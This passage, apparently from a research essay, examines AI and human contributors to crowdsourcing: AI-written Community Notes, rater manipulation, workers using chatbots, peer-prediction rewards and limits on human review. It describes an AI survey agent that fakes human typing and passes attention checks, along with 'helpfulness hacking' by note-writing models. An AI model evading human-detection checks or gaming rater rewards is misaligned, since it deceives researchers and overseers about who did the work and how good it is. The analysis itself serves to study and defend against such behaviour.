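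Li and Bakker's AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and later notes get less exposure. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. This matters because a note's score is pulled towards zero when it has few ratings. For example, a note with average support of 0.5 would be shown if it had 51 ratings but not if it had 22.

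The success rate also depends on which notes a study counts. Purnell calculates a second rate using only notes that raters accepted or rejected, and gets 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. This excludes notes that too few people rated, but it also excludes notes that stayed undecided because only one side liked them, which are failures too. A writer that deletes weak notes before raters can reject them would also score higher on this measure.

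Li and Bakker tried to make the comparison fairer in two ways. First, they modelled individual ratings, adjusting for differences between raters and between notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. Because a note needs support from both sides, the small gain on the right limits how much the larger gains help.

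Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have been shown was not. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. So raters liked this writer's notes a little better than human notes on the same posts, but by much less than Purnell's raw figures suggest. Li and Bakker built the writer with models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

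The AI's clearest weakness was judging whether a post needed a note. Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note called it unnecessary 37% of the time when AI wrote it and 26% when a human did. Purnell found a similar pattern and gives the example of a note that correctly explained a meme character's origin under a post that was only making a joke.

Raters stopped some serious mistakes. CJR reports that they voted not to show an AI note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. But contributors can see a note before X decides whether to show it, and raters can't keep people from sharing the draft. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later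 deleted.

### The shortage of ratings

About 88% of notes never get past the "needs more ratings" stage, a share that DiResta says has barely changed in three years. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of these notes had fewer than ten ratings. Ten is about the minimum a note needs before X will show it.

Laprevotte looked for notes that would qualify if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. Of 529,847 stalled notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions, 33.7% had average support above 0.40 but too few ratings to reach the required score. Purnell used a different method and found a similar share, classifying 7,040 of 22,499 stalled AI notes (31%) as short of reviewers rather than blocked for one-sided support.

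Waiting rarely helps. Among the older notes in Laprevotte's group, 69% got no more ratings from established raters after the first three days.

Some of these notes would have failed anyway. A high average from five people is often partly luck, and it would tend to fall as more people rated the note. Purnell projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes would succeed if enough people rated them. He calls this estimate conservative, but it is probably too high, because it assumes that the notes people ignored are as good as the ones they rated. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful.

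More ratings also wouldn't help when the two sides disagree about the facts. The rule that keeps partisan notes off the site also keeps accurate ones off when the subject is partisan enough. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and the governor disputed the claims, and both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none were published.

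### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to publish more notes without asking for more ratings. The rule shows a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published, whatever their subject. It compares four things for raters on each side of the political divide: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strongly partisan records. The new note must do at least as well on all eight counts. It must also have a minimum amount of support and still qualify if one more person gives it the worst possible rating. The rule blocks any note whose ratings are no better on any count than those of a note X has already rejected.

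Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using older notes as precedents. To judge quality, the test used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random:

| Notes published by | Number | Ratings that were helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| The rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

Using the rule alongside X's system would publish 39% more notes. On notes that both would publish, the rule would be a median of 0.9 hours faster. Requiring 50 precedents instead of five cut the number of extra notes to 13,632 and hardly changed their quality. Removing the allowance for one more bad rating mattered much more. The rule then added 139,019 notes, and their helpful share fell to 82.7%.

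The extra notes were about as good as those that only X published, but worse than X's published notes as a whole, which had a helpful share of 90.8%. About a third of the notes added before their status locked no longer met the rule's own standard by the time of the lock. X could keep checking the added notes and withdraw those that fail, but people would already have seen them. A replay of old data also can't show how publishing a note changes the ratings it gets afterwards.

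A simpler change might work as well. Laprevotte loosened a reconstruction of X's newer scoring model so that it published about as many extra notes as the precedent rule. The notes that only the loosened model added got slightly better ratings than those that only the precedent rule added. The shortage justifies a live trial of both approaches.

### Coordinated raters

Publishing notes on less evidence can make the system easier to manipulate. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding the precedent rule made it harder for coordinated raters to remove good notes but easier for them to get other notes published. With the rule, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's core algorithm alone. Five accounts acting together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version of the rule reduces this kind of promotion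 but loses nearly half of the extra notes and most of the gain in speed.

The existing algorithm also has weaknesses. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated a coordinated group making up about 20% of raters and found that it could suppress every helpful note with the slant it targeted without affecting other notes. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated raters could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They say X has since deployed countermeasures.

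All these results come from simulations of the core algorithm, and X has other defences, such as software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together. But the threat also exists outside simulations. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to its investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on the programme.

### How people improve AI drafts

Since February 2026, people have also been able to help AI write notes. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note". Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts by early May.

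About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note or similar policy questions, 16% were requests for more context, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok acted on 38% of suggestions that criticized its sources, the highest rate for any type, but on only 1% of those that expressed value judgements.

The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts. The largest gains, about 0.08 to 0.09 each, followed suggestions that challenged a claim, raised policy questions or corrected the wording. Gains were smaller after suggestions from strongly partisan raters.

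These gains may overstate how much the suggestions helped. X replaces a draft more readily if raters have rejected it, so many revised drafts have unusually low early scores. A second group of raters would probably have scored some of them higher without any changes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. De and colleagues accounted for the starting score when they compared types of suggestion, but they had no control group of unrevised drafts.

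Even after revision, few collaborative notes succeeded:

| Type of note | Shown | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.0% | 23 |
| AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

The 1.8% may count each version separately. Even then, at most about 3% of the posts had a collaborative note that was shown.

One problem is that every version of a note starts without ratings. Suppose 20 people rate a note, with average support of 0.8. If they all rate one version, it scores 0.55 and X can show it. If they are spread evenly over four versions, each scores 0.29, which is too low for X to show any of them. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion has changed. That seems well worth trying, because the present design penalises revising a note.

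About 77% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other human or AI note, so the low success rate may be partly due to these posts being harder or attracting less attention.

### Human writers and the pull of ratings

Human participation had begun to fall before AI writers arrived. According to a 2025 article in Indicator, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month of 2024, and the number mostly declined in 2025. Of those who started in the first half of 2023, 63% were still writing after six months, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

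Having a first note shown seems to encourage people to keep contributing. The researchers compared contributors whose first notes scored just above and just below 0.40. The notes were probably about equally good, but X showed only those above 0.40, and their writers were 5% more likely to write again. If AI writers take up raters' time or get to popular posts first, fewer newcomers will have their first notes shown.

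There was little sign in the first months that AI was displacing human writers. Purnell found that people wrote between 60,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes a month to more than 8,000. But these totals could hide a loss of occasional writers, and the period ended before AI was writing half of the notes that X showed.

Li, De and colleagues worried about how people would respond to competition from AI and about what the AI would learn. They proposed training AI writers on the community's ratings, but warned that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model gets better at sounding neutral and well sourced without being more accurate. The model might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody.

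X now trains one of the Community Writer's two writing models on what raters have found helpful. Another model predicts which drafts raters will like and discards the rest, and quotas also reward writers for notes that raters like. There are about 66 drafts for every note shown, so this filtering would favour notes that please raters even if the writing models had learned nothing from raters.

There is no clear evidence so far that this has made notes less accurate. In Li and Bakker's study, unsatisfied raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, and the AI cited somewhat more reliable sources. But raters can't report errors they don't notice, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source that it links to. Li and Bakker, Purnell, and Miller and colleagues all measured success by ratings, so none of them could detect a note that was persuasive but wrong.

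One system writes more than half of the notes that X shows, so a mistake that it tends to make and raters tend to miss could appear under many posts. X could measure how often this happens by having independent fact-checkers examine a random sample of shown notes without knowing which ones AI wrote.

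## How contributors game rewards and checks

X has no way to count true notes, so it rewards AI writers for notes that raters like. Most human computation projects have a similar problem. They want careful, honest work, but they can reward only something that usually goes with it, such as agreement with other contributors or a right answer to a test question. Some contributors find ways to earn the reward without working carefully or honestly.

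Contributors can undermine a project in four ways, which need different defences. Some make little effort and give whatever answer is quickest. Some collude by agreeing on answers or trading accounts. Some sabotage the result, and others pass off a machine's output as their own. Random careless answers partly cancel out in a vote, but coordinated or copied answers do not. Machine output can be accurate and still be useless to a researcher who wanted to know what people think.

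### Easy answers in the ESP Game

The ESP Game, which went online in August 2003, gave two players points when they typed the same word for an image. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) explains that the server paired strangers at random and showed both the same image. Neither could see what the other typed, and they had two and a half minutes to match on up to 15 images. The game never asked them to describe the image, but the image was all they had in common, so the word they agreed on was usually a good label.

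The quickest way to match is to type something obvious like "man" or "picture", which is of little use to a search engine. Von Ahn and Dabbish therefore made each agreed word taboo the next time the image appeared, with up to six taboo words per image, so players had to look for something more specific. A match was also worth more points if the image had more taboo words (von Ahn, 2006, *Games with a Purpose*).

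Taboo words solved only part of the problem. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic) points out that the game still encouraged obvious labels, which a language model could often deduce from the labels an image already had. If "beach" and "sea" are taboo, for example, "sand" is a good guess even for someone who hasn't seen the picture. A player who types it has followed the rules and may well be right, but has added very little information.

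Von Ahn and Dabbish also planned for collusion. If a popular website told everyone to type "a" for every image, players would match immediately and the labels would be worthless. Random pairing protects the game from a small group of cheaters. If 10% of players follow the plan, only about 1% of pairs consist of two cheaters. A sudden drop in the time players take to agree would reveal a larger group, and the server could then pair people with recordings of earlier games.

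Collusion on paid surveys is well documented. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found social networks where people swapped ways of getting into surveys, and Facebook posts where they bought and sold worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English.

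### Sabotage in the Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $50,000 to whoever could reassemble a set of shredded documents. A team from the University of California San Diego put the scraps on a shared online board and recruited about 3,500 people to move them around. Federal News Network reported that if the team won, each person would get a dollar for every piece they placed correctly, their recruiter would get 50 cents, and the recruiter's recruiter would get 25 cents.

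The team had two documents left to reassemble on the fifth day when attackers scattered the pieces. One of its leaders recalls in Nautilus that thousands of hours of work disappeared in seconds. More attacks followed, and the team's winning streak ended. Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues later analysed the moves in *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (2014). One attack lasted 72 minutes, but the attackers were active for only 19 of them. They left people most of an hour to repair the damage before striking again.

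The pay scheme gave no protection against a saboteur who didn't want the money. The shared board made the problem worse because every move took effect at once, and scattering pieces is much faster than fitting them together. In a vote, the other participants can outvote a saboteur's wrong answer. The team could roll the board back to an earlier state, but doing so erased any honest moves made since. It would also have been hard to block attackers automatically, as Stefanovitch and colleagues found that people undoing the damage sometimes moved pieces in the same pattern as attackers.

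### Crowd workers who use language models

Once chatbots were widely available, crowd workers could easily pass off machine output as their own. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using their keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, it estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords, so a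 requester who wanted only good summaries might have been better off allowing it.

Suspicious behavior varies greatly between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They flagged participants as suspicious if they both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% also came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

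The groups had only about 50 people each, so the 8% is four people, and nobody knows for certain who used AI. But the suspects' answers looked different from the others'. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing, while only one of the other participants chose a scientist. The suspects also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, although current chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think the suspects may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

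Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have replaced one kind of gaming with another. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave low-effort answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The keystroke record was missing in 13.7% of cases, perhaps because people had disabled the tracking software.

### An AI respondent that passes attention checks

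All these workers were people who used AI for part of a job. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an agent that completes the whole survey. One layer of software reads each page and enters the answers. It imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types one key at a time with occasional typos. The other layer is a language model, in this case OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words. The model receives a made-up person's age, education, income and other details, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent.

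Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, such as instructions to choose a particular option, 300 times each. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also did well on "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Completing such a task suggests that the respondent is a bot, and the agent declined 97.7% of the time.

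In the result that got most attention, Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The numbers are small mainly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a two-point lead is 32 people, so 33 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it, whether they came from an AI agent or from 33 dishonest people. AI changes the price of a fake answer, which Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) gives as five cents.

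In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's paper fails to distinguish three things: people who get help from AI, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that stays on a survey panel for months without human help. Westwood demonstrated only the second. A panel that tracks its members' devices and past behaviour might notice an agent that would pass any single survey's checks. Westwood says that an attacker would have to create accounts and get panels to select them, but did not test how hard this is. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

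*The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, a further reply in Research Live, notes that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people, and invites Westwood to test the agent against Prolific's checks. That would be a fair test, but more convincing if someone other than Prolific ran it.

### The newest estimates

Prolific has also measured how common AI agents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 people. Westwood replied that outsiders can't check the detector and that Prolific has a financial stake in the results.

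The best estimates so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, to measure how often each test wrongly flagged a person. They kept the five that worked best, including typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that an agent reads but a person doesn't see. Of the 211 people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five.

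| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries probably written with AI | 33–46% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 83.7% | 8% |
| Prolific's study | Responses flagged by its detector | 16% | Under 1% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failed any of five AI tests | 41.0% | 6.0–19.6% |

The first two rows are about people using chatbots, and the last two are attempts to detect agents. But an honest person who looks something up or pastes an answer at home could also fail the newest tests, so the bottom row may overstate the number of agents. Prolific's 6.0% wasn't significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. Amazon later closed the worst platform, Mechanical Turk, permanently on 30 September, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

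The bottom row could also be too low if good agents went undetected. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave an extended version of Westwood's prompt to three commercial agents, and the tests caught all of them when they worked without human help. But these agents lacked Westwood's software for imitating human typing, and typing rhythm was the most effective test, so this doesn't show that the tests would catch Westwood's agent. Better evidence is that the tests caught all six agents that independent experts built to avoid detection without having seen the tests.

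None of the tests caught a seventh agent, although it didn't attempt one of the five. Its designer knew the tests and could practise on them. The agent cost $6.23 to run, and the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, don't find that gap very reassuring, because AI costs have been falling quickly and people can learn from each published set of tests what their agents need to hide.

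Agents that can finish a survey, but not necessarily pass its checks, are already cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents. Three used freely downloadable models on a single computer, so their only running cost was electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. No published test has yet found an agent this cheap that passes every check, but Rilla and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026 and did not try to optimise the agents.

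In their data, written answers separated agents from people best, but that result compares group averages, and a project has to judge individuals. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors did little better than chance on agents playing a particular person. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a score of 0.75, a project that automatically rejected suspected agents would also reject many real people.

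### Paying for agreement

A project can try to make honest work pay best instead of trying to catch cheats. When nobody knows the right answers, peer prediction does this by paying contributors according to how their reports compare with other people's.

The simplest reward scheme gives two workers a reward whenever they agree, as the ESP Game did. Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions, the correct answer is "yes" for half of them, and two honest workers are each right 80% of the time with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both instead answer "yes" to everything, they earn the reward every time, even though half their answers are wrong. Rewarding agreement therefore rewards workers for always giving the common answer.

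If a system rewards two workers whenever their answers agree, they can collect the full reward by always saying "yes". Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by subtracting how often the two workers' answers match on unrelated tasks. For example, honest workers who agree on 68% of shared tasks and, by chance, on 50% of unrelated ones earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two workers who always say "yes" agree on every task, shared or unrelated, so they earn nothing.

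| Two workers | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on unrelated tasks | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one copies a model that is 95% accurate | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Both copy the same model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone makes full effort and reports honestly, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and no other stable arrangement pays better. The proof assumes that a worker who makes no effort can only guess, and that honest workers agree only because they are observing the same truth. Both assumptions fail when workers share a language model, because they can get a good answer from it without effort, and two workers who copy it agree even where it is wrong.

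Two strangers who open the same chatbot may get the same answers without conspiring, whereas colluders in the ESP Game would have needed a website to tell them what to type. In the last row, each worker earns 0.50 even if the model's answers have nothing to do with the truth, as long as it answers "yes" about half the time and gives both workers the same answers.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the rule to questions with more than two possible answers, but the extension has the same weakness. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix in which the requester also asks a language model the questions, then compares workers only within groups of tasks that the model answered the same way. Two workers who copied that model answer "yes" to every task in the "yes" group, so they agree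 as often on different tasks as on the same task, and earn nothing.

Honest workers still earn something, because they notice when the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, independently of the workers' errors, each honest worker says "yes" to 68% of the tasks in the "yes" group. Two of them agree on 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of unrelated tasks and 68% of shared ones, so they earn the difference, about 0.115. If the model is right 95% of the time, they earn only 0.034. As the model improves, people add less to it and honest workers become harder to tell from copiers.

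Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on real labels, replacing some workers with simulated cheats. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the chance that a real worker outscored a cheat who used GPT-4 or answered carelessly rose from 0.70 under the older rule to 0.85. On three kinds of offensive-content labels, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02. The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheats. If the models differ, much of the cheats' suspicious agreement can remain. The method also doesn't protect against someone who works out an honest answer and then blends it with the model's. The models in the experiment are now old, and honest workers' advantage could be smaller if cheats used stronger ones.

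*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to contributors that are openly AI. Language models answered questions honestly or deceptively, and a much smaller model helped to score them. The scores separated honest from deceptive participants more sharply as the number of participants grew. This is promising for supervising models that try to mislead, but the method could still reward honest models that agree because they share a mistake.

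### What each defence assumes

Most projects rely on simpler protections, which were designed with careless or dishonest people in mind. Some of them fail when the contributor is a capable AI agent:

| Defence | What it assumes | Against a capable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | Cheats get them wrong | Still measures accuracy, but the agent passes |
| Identity checks | The person who passes the check does the work | Limits the number of accounts, but not who answers |
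| Delayed scoring against outcomes | The truth will come out, and contributors will wait for it | Still works |
| Reputation | The account keeps the same owner and habits | Works until the account changes hands or the model changes |
| Limits on volume | Extra accounts are hard to get | Still works if identity checks do |

Gold questions, whose answers are already known, can select for AI agents. If contributors must get at least eight out of ten right, an honest person who is right 80% of the time passes 68% of the time, and an agent that is right 95% of the time passes 99% of the time. Even when all contributors are people, Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it wasteful to use as many of these questions as it would take to keep everyone honest. They also mention the concern that students who grade carefully during a trial period will stop once they qualify.

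Xu and Malkin's results suggest that a good reputation doesn't rule out AI use. Everyone in their study had an approval rate above 98%, including the Mechanical Turk group in which five out of six people were suspected of using AI. The rate measures how often earlier requesters accepted someone's work, and a requester who can't recognise AI text will accept it.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest making identity checks stricter by using video, eye tracking and other physical signals, which are harder to fake than typing. But they warn that the people most likely to refuse, such as undocumented workers and political minorities, are among those that online surveys were most valuable for reaching. A verified person can also still read a chatbot's answer off another screen.

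Scoring forecasts against outcomes is the hardest check to game because it doesn't matter who made the forecast. A bot that predicts elections well has earned its score, even if it copied a market price. This method can't check opinions, such as what a person thinks about drones, because no later event will reveal them.

Limits on volume cap the damage from bad contributions, though they don't separate them from good ones. If the Shredder team had let newcomers move only a few pieces an hour, nobody could have used one account to scatter the board in seconds. An attacker with a hundred accounts could still have done it, so how well the limit works depends on how well the project checks who opens accounts.

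### Admitting AI contributors under their own label

Since no defence reliably shows that a human did the thinking, there is a good case for letting AI agents contribute openly wherever a project needs correct answers and it doesn't matter who supplies them. Stall Catchers did this with its bots, and Community Notes does it with AI writers. When contributors say which model they used, the project can discount copies of the same model, limit how much each model submits, and choose the right model for a repair like the one by Zhang, Pang and colleagues.

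A ban on AI gives people a reason to hide that they used it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 participants on Prolific admitted to using AI, although five had pasted text in suspicious ways. When Xu and Malkin tried browser agents from several companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. But when Rilla and colleagues instructed nine AI systems to pose as human, only one regularly disclosed that it was AI.

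Contributors won't label machine answers honestly if they earn more by passing them off as human. If a project pays a dollar for a human answer and a cent for a machine's, people with cheap agents will submit the agents' answers as their own. Paying the same for equally useful work removes that incentive, but it makes sense only if the project has no preference between human and machine answers.

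Opinion surveys need answers from people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that an AI agent can describe using a shampoo but has never used one. A survey project therefore has to find real people and pay to check that the answers are theirs. It can at least compare its online answers with a smaller sample taken in person, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues did when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk group and 0.86 in person. After they removed everyone who had failed an AI-detection test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

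## When human attention runs out

Checking contributors and their answers takes people's time, and AI agents can now produce work much faster than people can check it. When they do, items pile up waiting for a reviewer, or reviewers keep pace by looking less carefully.

### How much a team can check

An oversight node can keep up only if

items per day × share sent to people × checks per item < checks people can make per day.

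Suppose a system handles 5,000 items a day, sends 10% of them to people and has two people check each one. That takes 1,000 checks a day. A team that can make exactly 1,000 has no slack. Items don't arrive evenly, and unfinished checks from a busy day carry over to the next, but the team can't save up time left over on a quiet day. The backlog therefore tends to grow even though the team's capacity matches the average workload.

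The simplest model of this has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and checks that vary in length. If "load" is the share of the reviewer's time that the work would fill, the average wait before a check begins is

average length of a check × load/(1 − load).

With checks that take an hour on average, the waits are:

| Load | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
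| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

If several reviewers shared one queue, waits would be shorter at the same load, but they would still climb steeply near 100%. In this model, when reviewers are idle for a tenth of the day, filling half of that time with more work doubles the wait.

### What each remedy costs

The team in the example can get below its limit in several ways:

| Change | Checks per day | Price |
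|---|---|---|
| Send 8% of items to people instead of 10% | 800 | The machine decides 100 more items alone |
| Check each item once instead of twice | 500 | No second reviewer catches a slip |
| Have a machine discard 30% of the items sent to people | 700 | Nobody sees what it wrongly discards |
| Accept only 4,000 submissions | 800 | Good submissions wait or go elsewhere |
| Check a random 5% of all items once | 250 | Most bad items get through |

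Assigning one reviewer to each routed item instead of two saves the most reviewer time without leaving any of those items unread, but it can let many more bad items through. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of bad items, two reviewers together miss only 4%.

The random audit is the cheapest option. If people audit a share a of the items, an auditor spots a bad item with probability s, and there are m bad items, the chance of catching at least one is

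1 − (1 − as)^m.

With a 5% audit, 80% detection and 20 bad items, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The audit would catch 0.8 of the 20 on average, so it does very little to keep bad items out. It is better at revealing a lasting fault. If the machine makes 20 such errors every day, the audit has a 98% chance of finding at least one within five days. For a 95% chance on the first day, people would need to audit about 17% of the items.

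An audit therefore suits a system whose mistakes each do little harm and can be reversed, such as a galaxy catalogue, but it is a poor safeguard if one bad item can do serious harm. The formula also assumes that auditors can recognise every kind of error. If they can't recognise errors in a certain kind of item, s is zero for that kind and a bigger sample won't help.

### Why people miss rare errors

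The 80% detection rate in the example may be too generous, because people miss a larger share of targets that rarely appear. In an experiment reported in *Nature* in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, rather like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who seldom found a tool gave up searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

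Experts have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

A machine that is nearly always right creates these conditions for its reviewers. If 99% of its answers are correct, an auditor is looking for something that turns up once in 100 items. If that rarity cuts detection from 80% to 50%, the 5% audit's chance of catching any of the 20 bad items falls from 56% to about 40%. A better machine still results in fewer missed errors overall, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. This drop in detection adds to over-reliance, since a reviewer who has seen the machine's answer already has a reason to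 stop looking.

Projects can make errors less rare by planting some. In a batch of 1,000 items with ten real errors, adding 100 known errors raises the share of items with errors from 1% to 10% and adds a tenth to the workload. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and the simulated lenses in Space Warps also made lenses less rare for its volunteers. The planted errors also serve as gold questions. But making errors more common also tends to produce more false alarms, because rarity seems to make people more reluctant to say "yes" rather than less able to see the errors.

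People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of mostly harmless items. Programming agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure can't establish that people approve without reading, though it is often taken as a sign that they do. To test this, someone would have to insert harmful requests and count how many people approve them.

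Another Anthropic analysis from early 2026 found that new users let Claude Code work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to use limited attention if the damage can be undone, though these numbers don't measure how many harmful actions either group missed.

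Anthropic also built a classifier to make many of these decisions for the user. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted. That miss rate is high for a safeguard, but a tired person might do no better.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Several organisations ran short of reviewers in 2026. One was arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could write papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well above it, but AI tools have removed that limit.

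On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to allow each submitter only two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. The monthly totals before and after are as follows:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, with the cap | 42,152 |

The first three figures come from arXiv, and the last comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 per 100.

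Submissions reached a record in October, 4.4% above September's total. But October has an extra day, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, the monthly total had grown by an average of 2.8% a month. One month is too little to tell whether the cap slowed this growth, but the cap clearly didn't reverse it.

This may be because the cap limits papers per submitter but not the number of submitters, and most researchers never wrote three papers a month. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, notes that the cap applies only to the submitter, not to every author, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

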